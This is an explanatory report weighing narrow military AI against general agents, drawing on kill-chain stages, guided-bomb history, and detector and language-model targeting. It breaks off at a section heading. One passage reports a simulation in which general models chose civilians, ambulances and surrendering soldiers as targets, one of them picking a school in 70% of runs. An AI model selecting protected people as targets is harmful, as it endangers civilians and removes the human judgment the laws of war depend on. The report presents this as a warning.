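# Military advantage from specialized AI compared with general AI agents

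## Narrow systems, general agents and kinds of military advantage

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks as different as spotting vehicles in drone video, scheduling repairs and defending computer networks. A defence ministry can buy a separate system for each task. It can also use a general model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for many tasks, increasingly as an agent that plans and carries out a series of steps. Money, computing power and skilled staff are scarce, so the ministry has to decide how to divide them between specialized systems and a general one.

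The United States is paying for both specialized and general AI. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for general models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a push to set up the autonomous weapons command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

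The answer also matters for arms control. States that fear general AI could agree to a narrow-only limit, which would let them field task-specific military AI but no general models or agents. A state would give up little under this limit if narrow systems deliver nearly all of the military benefit, so it might well sign. But if general agents bring a large extra advantage, a state that complies risks losing to one that cheats.

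### Terms

A narrow system is an AI system trained and fielded for one task or a few related tasks. The usual example is the Pentagon's Maven project, which began in 2017. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes Maven as detecting and identifying objects in imagery and video, which directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

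A general model, usually a large language model or one that also takes in images and sound, can handle many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. A supply clerk and an intelligence officer can ask the same model unrelated questions. On 31 August 2026, Pentagon officials announced the addition of Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI portal, which already had Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

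An agent is a general model that uses tools to carry out a sequence of steps towards a goal. US Army Cyber Command began building agents in April 2026 for a few roles, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), it had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, whose work includes attacking and defending networks. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said that for now a human checks all the agents' work.

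Many fielded products fall between these types. These composite systems combine several narrow models with ordinary software and sometimes a general model. One example is the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir built and that grew out of the original Maven project. When such a product performs well, the result alone does little to show which component was responsible.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), each contributor uses their own definition, but the editors note that most share a few elements: performance at or above the human level, across a general range of tasks, with some autonomy. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, uses the term for everything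 from current models to superintelligence. No armed force is known to field AGI, but US law requires the Pentagon to plan for it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence law, orders a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI and to report by 31 January 2027. The section's list of definitions does not include AGI.

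Official labels are a poor guide to whether a military AI system is narrow or general. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office", but the office's mission did not change, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). US officials now use "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, as MeriTalk points out, so an announcement about military superintelligence may concern a narrow system such as an image classifier. The Pentagon's total of 378 AI uses in February 2026 also does not separate narrow systems from general ones, and the cases that GAO examined ranged from automatic target recognition to agents.

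### Degrees of generality

Generality is a matter of degree, and it varies in at least two ways: the range of tasks a system can do and its autonomy, meaning how many steps it takes before a person intervenes. Targeting gets most of the attention, but *AI Beyond Weapons* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists 18 other military tasks for AI, and a system might cover one of them or most of them. A drone that picks out a vehicle and dives on it without further orders has a great deal of autonomy but can do very few tasks, while a chatbot that answers one question at a time on any subject can do many tasks but has little autonomy.

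The remaining difference between narrow and general systems is that general systems can learn a new task without retraining. If an enemy fields a new missile launcher, the owners of a conventional image detector have to collect labelled pictures of it and retrain the detector. A general model can try to identify the launcher at once, using a written description or a few examples in its instructions, though perhaps less accurately.

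People also classify the same technology differently. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Col. Faber, a US Army officer, counted both image recognition and language understanding as narrow tasks, in contrast to a "general purpose thinking machine" that nobody had properly defined. Two years later, language models are the standard example of general AI. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), adds that the boundary is blurring as general systems take over specialized functions, and that a general model may be "spiky", with extraordinary ability in a few areas such as cyber security. A narrow-only limit would need a cut-off on each of the three lines.

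Narrow systems should do well on well-defined problems where success can be measured. Pruet and colleagues, whose employer sells general models, hold that such models may matter most, but they draw a lesson from the past decade that favours specialization. They conclude that, given enough data and computing power, deep learning will solve any problem where success can be measured. Fearon, a sceptic about AGI's strategic effects, agrees that machine learning makes great advances on well-defined problems such as chess and image recognition. He thinks it will have more trouble where the result depends on getting large numbers of people to change what they do, as in turning a design for drone swarms into factories, training and units that can use them.

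### The kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The wording dates to October 1996, when the US Air Force's chief of staff, Gen. Ronald Fogleman, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The Air Force later added "engage" and "assess", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts. The six steps below follow the Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, which applies them to targets found too late to include in the day's plan. The uses of AI are possibilities, and later sections discuss how well they work.

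1. Find. Sensors detect a possible target, following a collection plan that reflects the commander's priorities. An image model can scan far more video than a team of analysts could watch, and a language model can search reports for hints about where to look.
2. Fix. Staff confirm what the object is and where it is, precisely enough to strike it. Software can merge radar, radio intercepts and imagery into one identity and one position.
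3. Track. Sensors keep hold of the target, and if they lose it the staff may have to fix it again or even find it again. A tracking model can recognise the same vehicle as it passes from one camera to the next. It can also run recorded data backwards to locate the base from which the vehicle came.
4. Target. Staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it, check the law of war, the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and the likely collateral damage, and obtain approval. An optimisation program can match weapons to targets, and a language model can look up restrictions and draft the request.
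5. Engage. Staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator. Guidance software can steer a drone through its last seconds, even after jamming has cut the radio link.
6. Assess. Sensors collect evidence of what the strike did. An image model can compare pictures from before and after, and a general model can set them beside written reports and suggest whether to strike again.

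Most of these jobs suit narrow systems because a developer can score the answer, such as whether a vehicle was a tank or whether a drone hit. The target step fits less well because much of it consists of reading, weighing rules and getting people to agree. The U.S. Air Force also singles it out as potentially the longest step, so headline speeds can mislead. In field tests that Breaking Defense (2020) described, an experimental Army AI found targets in satellite imagery and passed their coordinates to artillery in under 20 seconds. If approval then takes half an hour, cutting those 20 seconds to ten saves almost no time overall.

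Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, called this kind of acceleration powerful but narrow, and warned the military not to neglect wider uses such as planning deployments and controlling escalation. Researchers have nonetheless found the kill chain a convenient framework. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, examines the same six steps for ships under attack and looks for AI methods that could improve each one.

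### Engagements, campaigns and decisive advantage

A faster kill chain helps to win engagements, the single fights in which one side finds and hits the other first. To win a campaign, a commander also has to choose targets whose loss stops the enemy from doing something important, keep forces supplied for weeks or months, and adjust when the enemy does. The U.S. Air Force warns its staffs that people caught up in tactical detail can slide into "blind target servicing", hitting one target after another without a strategy. A force that does this could win most of its engagements and still fail to take or hold the ground it wanted.

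Advantages in individual engagements sometimes add up. Fearon credits early use of drones with helping Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine to stall Russian advances. How such advantages add up is less clear. Black, Eken and colleagues observed in *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024) that much research on military AI had stayed at the tactical level. In a 2026 RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and several co-authors try to link that level to whole wars by examining four contests that run through them: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They write that researchers are still in the early stages of understanding how AI will change warfighting.

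Decisive advantage is a lead large enough for a state to impose terms on a major rival, including one with nuclear weapons. The obstacle is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. Submarines are the clearest example, because an attacker might destroy every missile silo and bomber base it can see, but missiles from submarines it cannot find can still destroy its cities. Pruet and colleagues note that three NATO countries and Russia rest much of their deterrence on the difficulty of finding these submarines.

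Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, uses North Korea to show how far nuclear weapons change the value of ordinary military strength. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy by comparison, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, great-power conflicts resembled wrestling matches, decided by size and skill. Conflicts between nuclear powers resemble auctions, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can hold out against a side with better tanks. On his account, AI would undo this only if it made possible a first strike that left nothing to retaliate with, or a near-perfect defence against whatever survived. Better image recognition on the battlefield does neither, even if it helps win many engagements.

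### Measuring what generality adds

At every level, the advantage of a general system should be measured against the best narrow systems combined with trained staff. Comparing an agent with people working by hand would overstate its advantage, because a cheaper tool could also have delivered some of the gains.

MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes a claim made in November 2026 by Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. He said an agent his team had built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. If the same cyber officers could have done the work in 25 hours with a purpose-built program, generality would account for 10 of the 85 hours saved and ordinary automation for the other 75. MeriTalk does not report a comparison with such a program, or whether the 15 hours include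 the time people spend checking the output.

The agent may also have an advantage that a count of hours leaves out, which is that a unit can build it for its own needs. Hetrick's team built it in a tent at Fort Campbell, and it is hard to imagine a contractor developing a product for one division's workflow. For a small or sudden task, there may be no narrow system available, and a fair comparison has to count that in the general system's favour.

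Evidence from war seldom shows whether narrow or general AI gives the greater military advantage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped US forces deliver over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during operations against Iran, as Task & Purpose reported. Even if these figures are exact, they don't show how many targets the same staff could have handled without AI, or with narrow AI alone. Iran is also a far weaker military power than the United States, and a system that works against it may fail against an enemy able to jam, deceive and hack on a large scale. The result also depended on munitions, sensors and years of intelligence work. The U.S. Air Force tells its planners to start analysing target systems well before a war, so part of the speed may have come from target lists that people had prepared long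 in advance.

Much of the evidence that would help separate these causes is secret. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) calls GAO's survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects a "rare look", and ten is a small sample of several hundred projects. Some of the data may not exist even in classified form, since three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires metrics for how new AI capabilities affect missions. Those metrics could show that an agent helps, but not necessarily that it beats the narrow alternative. An exercise could test this by giving two equally trained staffs the same scenario, sensors and narrow tools, and giving only one of them the agent.

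## Guided weapons as a precedent for advantage from narrow technology

Guided weapons have a long enough record to show how far a narrow technology can shift the balance between armed forces. A laser-guided bomb's guidance system only steers it to a spot of laser light on the target. In the Vietnam War, one aircraft often held the beam on the target while another dropped the bomb. People did almost everything else, including choosing the target and planning the raid.

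### Accuracy and the number of bombs

Engineers measure a bomb's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the bombs land. If the misses scatter around the aim point in the usual bell curve, equally in every direction, the chance that one bomb lands within a radius R is

P = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, this gives one half, as the definition requires.

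Suppose a bomb must land within 10 m of a target to destroy it. At a CEP of 60 m, one bomb has about a 1.9% chance of success, so it takes about 120 bombs to have a 90% chance of destroying the target. At a CEP of 5 m, a single bomb has about a 94% chance.

| CEP | Chance that one bomb lands within 10 m | Bombs for a 90% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.7% | 333 |
| 60 m | 1.9% | 120 |
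| 30 m | 7.4% | 30 |
| 10 m | 50% | 4 |
| 5 m | 94% | 1 |

The number of bombs needed grows with the square of the circular error probable (CEP), so halving the CEP from 60 m to 30 m saves 90 bombs, but halving it from 10 m to 5 m saves only three. Once a bomb reliably lands where the crew aims it, more accuracy adds little, and the hard part is knowing where to aim. The formula also leaves out some common failures. The crew may pick the wrong building, and a guided bomb that loses the laser spot can miss by far more than its CEP suggests.

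Bombing also became more accurate without guidance. Bloomgarden and Conetta compare the number of 2,000-pound bombs needed to hit a target of 6,000 square feet: 9,000 in the Second World War, 176 in Vietnam, and either 30 unguided bombs or one laser-guided bomb in the 1991 Gulf War. On these figures, unguided bombing had already improved 300-fold, presumably through better aircraft and aiming equipment. Guidance should therefore be credited only with the reduction from 30 bombs to one, and evidence from the Gulf War suggests that hitting a target took more than one guided bomb.

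### The Thanh Hoa bridge

The most famous demonstration of guided bombs was at the Thanh Hoa bridge, which carried a railway and a road towards the battlefields of South Vietnam. *The Tale of Two Bridges and The Battle for the Skies* (Lavalle, 1976), an official US Air Force history, describes a steel bridge 540 feet long and 56 feet wide, resting on a massive concrete pier in midstream and concrete abutments on the banks. The bridge was fourteenth on a list of 94 targets that the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved in April 1964. The first big raid, on 3 April 1965, involved 79 aircraft and failed to destroy it (Vietnam War Commemoration, *Attempts To Destroy The Thanh Hoa Bridge*).

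Pilots had little chance of hitting a chosen weak point on the bridge with an unguided bomb. Gen. John Vogt, who helped to plan the bombing, put the CEP of unguided bombs in combat at 250 to 350 feet, according to the writer Don Hollway. With a CEP of 300 feet, a bomb had about a 0.6% chance of landing within 28 feet, half the bridge's width, of its target. A crew would have needed about 380 bombs for a 90% chance of at least one such hit. Bombs did hit other parts of the bridge, but repair crews soon fixed the damage.

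According to the Air Force LeMay Center's *September LeMay Doctrine Paragon* (2024), US forces flew 873 sorties against the bridge and lost at least 11 aircraft before laser-guided bombs brought it down. In spring 1972, F-4 fighters dropped nine 3,000-pound laser-guided bombs, which struck the same spot repeatedly and wrecked the western abutment. Navy aircraft broke the centre span with more laser-guided bombs that October. Accounts differ on the date of the F-4 raid. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *27 Apr 1972* describes twelve aircraft knocking the bridge off its abutment that day, while the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of April 7*, which cites the official history, dates the successful raid to May.

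Comparing 873 sorties with a single raid somewhat overstates the guided bomb's advantage, because the earlier crews flew over several years with many kinds of weapon, and some of their damage may have lasted. Even so, destroying the bridge with unguided weapons alone would have taken more resources. The Air Force history *Gradualism on Trial* says laser guidance made true precision a reality by the end of the war, but darkness and bad weather remained obstacles. The loss of the bridge slowed the flow of supplies, but North Vietnam still won the war three years later.

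### From guided bombs to networks

In the late 1970s, US Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry, pursued what became known as the offset strategy. The Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks in Europe than NATO. Brown and Perry hoped to offset those numbers with better sensors and guided weapons, which would cost less than matching the Soviet force tank for tank.

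DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried out the idea in a programme called Assault Breaker, which began in 1978. An airborne radar would detect columns of armour far behind the front. A ground station would turn the radar tracks into coordinates, and a missile would fly there and release small munitions that homed in on individual tanks. The Pentagon never fielded Assault Breaker as a complete weapon, but the Army later returned to the combination of a missile and homing munitions. GAO's *Precision Guided Munitions* describes a plan for 1,806 missiles that would reach the target area by satellite navigation and then scatter munitions able to find their targets by sound, heat and radar.

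Every part of such a system is narrow, and the parts are worth much more together than alone. *Precision Strike*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, traces Soviet and American forecasts of a new kind of warfare to this idea of joining guided weapons to wide-area sensors and command networks. Soviet officers called the result a "reconnaissance-strike complex". *The Likely Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* explains that they called versions with short-range weapons, such as artillery, "reconnaissance-fire complexes". Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, argued in May 1984 that new conventional weapons were bringing the destructive power of ordinary forces closer to that of weapons of mass destruction. In the early 1990s, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment started an American debate on the same subject, under the name "revolution in military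 affairs".

### The 1991 Gulf War

Only 8% of the munitions that US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War were guided, although the war seemed to prove the forecasts right and television showed laser-guided bombs flying down ventilator shafts. Guided munitions accounted for about 84% of the munitions bill. An ordinary bomb cost $649 on average and a laser-guided one more than $30,000.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) compared claims by the Pentagon and manufacturers with strike records and damage assessments. The Pentagon had reported that 80% of the bombs dropped by its F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets. GAO put the chance that a planned F-117 strike would hit its target at 41 to 60%, partly because about a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data. The maker of the most advanced laser guidance kit had advertised "one target, one bomb". In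 GAO's sample of 20 targets, crews dropped at least two of these bombs on every target, and the average was four. The Pentagon replied that many of the targets were hardened shelters or bridges, which often need more than one bomb even after a direct hit. GAO agreed. This also limits what the CEP formula can show, because a bomb can land close to a target without destroying it.

Navy strikes on 13 bridges allow a rare direct comparison of guided and unguided bombs. Crews used 34 laser-guided bombs to bring down three spans, or about 11 per span, and 85 unguided bombs to bring down one. Guidance reduced the number of bombs by a factor of seven or eight, but the guided bombs cost $420,000 per span, compared with $120,000 for the unguided ones. GAO warns that the sample is small. The cost figures also exclude the extra flights that unguided bombing can require and its risk to crews.

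In *GAO Launches a Dud*, an editorial in the Air Force Association's magazine, John Correll objected that GAO's summary of its findings left the impression that precision weapons and stealth aircraft were no better than older, cheaper systems. That impression would be wrong, at least for guided bombs, because GAO itself accepts that small targets took far fewer guided bombs than unguided ones, especially from high altitude. GAO's findings are evidence against the advertised figures, but guided bombs still had a large advantage.

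Accurate weapons helped least when the Coalition did not know where its targets were. Air attacks on fixed targets brought down Iraq's electric grid and damaged up to 80% of its oil-refining capacity, but the hunt for mobile launchers of Scud ballistic missiles produced no confirmed kills. Planners identified fewer than 15% of Iraq's nuclear-related sites before the air campaign ended. When the ground attack began, after 38 days of bombing, more than 70% of the tanks in three divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, were still intact.

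The conditions also favored guided weapons. The Coalition had nearly six months to prepare, the desert offered little cover, and the Iraqis used few or no electronic countermeasures. Pilots could fly high to avoid anti-aircraft guns, although this put more cloud and smoke between their lasers and the ground. GAO noted in 1997 that some experts feared the satellite navigation that newer weapons would use could be jammed. Russian forces have since jammed it in Ukraine.

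### Technology, skill and Iraqi errors

The ground war lasted about 100 hours, and analysts still disagree about why it went so well for the Coalition. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle tried to explain why the Coalition's loss rate was so low. It was less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 war, which some forecasters had used as a model of a one-sided victory. Biddle argued that technology and skill multiplied each other's effects. Iraqi units prepared their positions badly and didn't arrange enough warning of an attack, and Coalition troops were skilled enough to exploit those mistakes with new weapons.

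Biddle supported this with a combat simulation called Janus. In it, two Iraqi errors in an otherwise flawless defence were enough to give US forces the openings they needed. When he kept the difference in skill but gave the Coalition less advanced equipment, US losses rose about tenfold. Skill alone therefore did not reproduce the historical result, and he argued that new technology would not have done so against a highly skilled defender.

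Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied to four critics, and his summaries of their views may not be generous. One of them, Daryl Press, argued that either skill or technology alone would have been enough. At Burqan, US Marines without the most advanced equipment defeated an Iraqi attack without loss, which Press took as proof that skill sufficed. At Wadi al Batin, he argued, Iraqi tanks hit American M1 tanks at close range but could not pierce their armour, so technology also sufficed.

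Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were defending, or striking Iraqis on the move, and that both are easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi T-72 tanks scored a total of between four and about 11 hits at point-blank range. Even this poor shooting knocked out four M1s, whose armour is thinner at the sides and rear, and better crews would have looked for shots at those areas.

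Of the other critics, Thomas Keaney implied that air technology mattered most, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts pointed to "situation awareness", meaning how well troops understand what is happening around them. Biddle rejected both explanations.

Press and Biddle partly answer different questions, because Press explains why the win was lopsided and Biddle explains why the winners lost so few people. Biddle has the better case on the second question, but his main evidence is a simulation whose results depend on its assumptions about the soldiers on each side. If he is right, the Gulf War shows what narrow technology can do to an enemy that makes many mistakes, and a state should expect less from such technology against a well-trained major power. The same caution should apply to claims about the 2026 air campaign against Iran.

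### How long the lead lasted

US forces soon used guided weapons routinely. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Paul Kaminski, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that guided weapons made up over 90% of US ordnance in Bosnia in 1995 and that each target took between one and two of them. That campaign was far smaller than the Gulf War, so expensive weapons could make up a much larger share of those used.

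*The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (Watts, 2011) reports that by the early 2000s the United States was still the only country with long-range reconnaissance-strike complexes of global reach. Many observers in the early 1990s had expected other countries to catch up quickly. One likely reason they didn't is that a guided bomb is much easier to copy than the organisation behind it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Coalition's 40,000 strike sorties depended on 50,000 support sorties, including refuelling, jamming and fighter patrols, and on staffs who could coordinate them all.

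The lead eroded anyway, because rivals could counter it without copying all of it. Watts (2013) warned in *The Evolution of Precision Strike* that rivals' accurate weapons and sensors could create "no-go" zones for US forces in Asia and the Middle East. To do this, China needs missiles that can hit airfields and ships within reach of its own coast, which is a smaller and cheaper task than striking targets across the world. Even armed groups can now do some of this. The Houthis in Yemen have fired anti-ship missiles at vessels in the Red Sea since late 2023.

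Wider access to precision weapons has not made them decisive on their own. Friedman (2024), in *Reconnaissance-Strike Tactics*, argues that a new way of fighting has matured around guided munitions, but also quotes the analysts Franz-Stefan Gady and Michael Kofman, who found that Ukraine had worn down Russian forces mainly by attrition and massed fire rather than by manoeuvre and precision strike.

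### The strength of the precedent

The history of guided weapons is good evidence that a state can gain a large conventional military lead from narrow technology and keep much of it for two decades. A state that accepted a limit allowing only narrow AI would still have that route to advantage.

The precedent of guided weapons is weaker evidence about what general AI would add, because no armed force in 1991 had a general machine to compare with the narrow ones. People did the general work of choosing targets, writing doctrine and coordinating thousands of flights, and rivals probably found this work the hardest to copy. The bombing record cannot show whether AI agents will become able to do much of it, but if they do, a latecomer might catch up faster than China or Russia did.

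Precision weapons also did not end nuclear deterrence. The Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear parity with the United States by the early 1970s, and guided bombs did not change that. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Moscow cooperated with Washington in 1991, according to War on the Rocks, so the Gulf War did not test the American lead against a nuclear rival. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO governments sent weapons but kept their own forces out of the fighting, in part because they feared nuclear escalation. This does not prove that a precise enough force could never disarm a nuclear power, since nobody has tried. But the Coalition could not confirm that it had destroyed a single Scud launcher, even though it controlled the skies over the desert, and a missile submarine at sea is much harder to find.

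## Finding targets with sensor models and reading intelligence with language models

In 1991 the Coalition had accurate bombs but could not find Iraq's Scud launchers. Project Maven built its detectors for this kind of search. The US military has since added language models, which can search text for clues about the same targets.

### From labelled video to an alert

To build a detector like Maven's, people first draw boxes around objects in video and label each box, for instance as a truck or a tank. Maven's first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm in war. During training, the model predicts each object's location and type. A program compares the predictions with the labels, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the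 error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. The developers then test the model on labelled video that was not used in training.

The model produces a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each possible object. A larger system then takes some action when the score crosses a threshold, according to *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026). With Maven, the action is typically to alert an analyst, who compares the picture with other information and accepts or rejects the alert.

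Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real targets. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall, because the detector also flags targets with lower confidence scores, but it usually lowers precision.

Retraining a detector for new equipment or terrain takes time because staff have to label new footage, test the new version and send it to the units. In 2024 a US Army officer described a 90-day cycle for this. If an enemy starts hiding its launchers under a new kind of netting just after a cycle begins, the detector might miss many of them for three months or more.

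Analyst review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, warns that people may lose attention when their job is reduced to watching a display, and that they often trust the output of generally reliable models. The journalist Katrina Manson met an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). He had little information about why the machine had flagged each target.

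### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when its targets are rare. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. With 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, it flags 90 of the launchers and 999 of the 99,900 other vehicles, so only about 8% of its alerts are correct.

If p is the share of launchers among the vehicles, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

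precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If half of the vehicles were launchers, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%. A detector's precision in a test with many targets is therefore a poor guide to its precision in a search for a few launchers in a large country.

A detector with 8% precision can still be very useful. If an analyst needs two minutes to check a vehicle, checking all 100,000 would take more than 3,300 hours, while checking only the 1,089 alerts would take about 36. But a force that struck every alert without checking would hit about 11 other vehicles for each launcher. Raising the detection threshold would only partly solve this problem. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and recall to 70%, the detector would flag 70 launchers and about 100 other vehicles.

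Adding a second sensor can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose a radar has the same 90% recall and 1% false-alarm rate as the camera, and its errors are independent, meaning that the radar is no more likely to be wrong about a vehicle when the camera is wrong about it. If the system raises an alert only when both sensors flag a vehicle as a launcher, 81 true alerts and about 10 false ones remain. Precision rises from 8% to 89%, but the system misses 19 launchers instead of 10.

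This gain depends heavily on independence. If the errors have a correlation of c, both sensors will mistake the same ordinary vehicle for a launcher with probability

f² + c·f(1 − f)

The same formula, with r in place of f, gives the chance that both detect a real launcher.

| Correlation between the sensors' errors | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 10 | 89% |
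| 0.1 | 82 | 109 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 84 | 307 | 21% |
| 1 | 90 | 999 | 8% |

A correlation of just 0.1 between the two sensors' errors produces 11 times as many false alerts as independent errors would. At a correlation of 1, the second sensor adds nothing. Errors can be correlated by accident, as when a fuel truck the size and shape of a launcher looks like one to both camera and radar. An enemy can also correlate them on purpose. A painted wooden launcher may fool only the camera, but adding metal reflectors may make it fool the radar too.

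### What language models add

A camera can show a truck beside a warehouse, but not who owns the warehouse or what an informant wrote about it last month. Much of that information is in reports, intercepted messages and documents in several languages, which a language model can translate and summarise.

An analyst queries an archive by typing a question. A search program retrieves passages that seem relevant, and the language model writes an answer based on them. A vision-language model also converts images into a numerical form that it can process together with words. An analyst with 91 launcher alerts could ask which of the sites appear in recent reports of fuel deliveries, even if the reports spell a village's name four different ways. The analyst could then ask the model to compare those reports with the images.

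US forces used both kinds of AI in the 2026 war against Iran. In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, Manson (2026) reports that AI did the first screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification and harder analysis, according to Capt. Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East. Unnamed people familiar with the operations told her that Anthropic's Claude, one of the language models in the Maven Smart System, was working well and had become central to the operations, but the article gives no measurements to support either claim.

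Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told lawmakers that AI tools had quickly downgraded highly classified intelligence so that drone operators could see it, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*. Speed matters because a target location may be useless if its classification delays it by an hour. Downgrading is largely a reading job, since someone has to find and remove whatever would reveal a secret source.

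According to GZERO Media, Manson has also said that the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. That would be a fivefold gain from generality, but the figures measure volume, not accuracy, and other improvements to the system over the same period may have contributed. If 50 people each spent 12 hours a day reviewing targets, the increase would cut the time for each target from 36 minutes to about seven. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may already be moving faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

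Large gains in speed were also possible before language models. In 2007 the National Security Agency set up the Real Time Regional Gateway in Iraq to help against roadside bombs. The system combined intercepted signals with satellite images, reports from the ground and material from raids, and processed the data there. Grossman and Goldman write that it cut the time for information to reach troops from days or weeks to hours or minutes. An army without general models could build something similar today, with separate programs for translation, search and picking names out of text. Its main disadvantage would be needing a programmer's help to answer questions that nobody had planned for, such as the one about fuel deliveries.

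### General models compared with specialist detectors

A vision-language model could in principle find the launchers as well as read about them. But developers usually test specialist detectors and general models differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. A general model often answers questions about an image, such as whether it contains an aircraft. A detector has to draw a box around every aircraft, and each box counts only if it overlaps enough with the correct one. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, and a common pass mark is 0.5.

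In this test, the same position error lowers the score more for small objects than for large ones. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 50 cm, a five-metre car is ten pixels long. If the model's ten-by-ten-pixel box is three pixels too far right and three too low, the overlap score is 0.32 and the detection fails. The same error with a 100-by-100-pixel box gives a score of 0.89. A model can therefore describe a car park correctly without locating the cars precisely enough to pass.

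General models are also at a disadvantage if they shrink large images before processing them. Shrinking an image from 10,000 pixels wide to 2,000 would reduce that car to two pixels. Users can split the image into tiles instead, but must then run a large, expensive model many times. A small detector can do this more cheaply and may be able to run on the drone itself. Grossman and Goldman argue that smaller specialized models trained on high-quality data often match or beat the largest models in their own field. They add that high-quality data on warfare is scarce, which limits general models, though it also limits anyone training a specialized one.

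Finding an object is also different from deciding whether to attack it. Vals AI, an American start-up, had leading American and Chinese models choose targets from drone and satellite images in simulated operations, according to Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства*. The models often chose civilians, ambulances and wounded or surrendering soldiers. In 70% of cases in one scenario, Claude Opus 5.5 selected a school in Minab, Iran, where a real US strike reportedly killed more than 150 civilians.

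These results are a serious warning against giving general models the final choice of target, but they do not show that specialist detectors would do better. An ordinary vehicle detector has no label for a surrendering soldier, and a building detector may mark a school only as a building. In both cases, a person must notice that the target is protected.

For now, it makes sense for specialist models to search the images and for a general model to help analysts with the text related to each detection. A general model can also run a specialist detector as a tool, which would give an analyst both in one interface. If a limit allowed only narrow AI, a state would lose the general model but keep the detector, so its image search would probably suffer little.

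### Maven's record in the field

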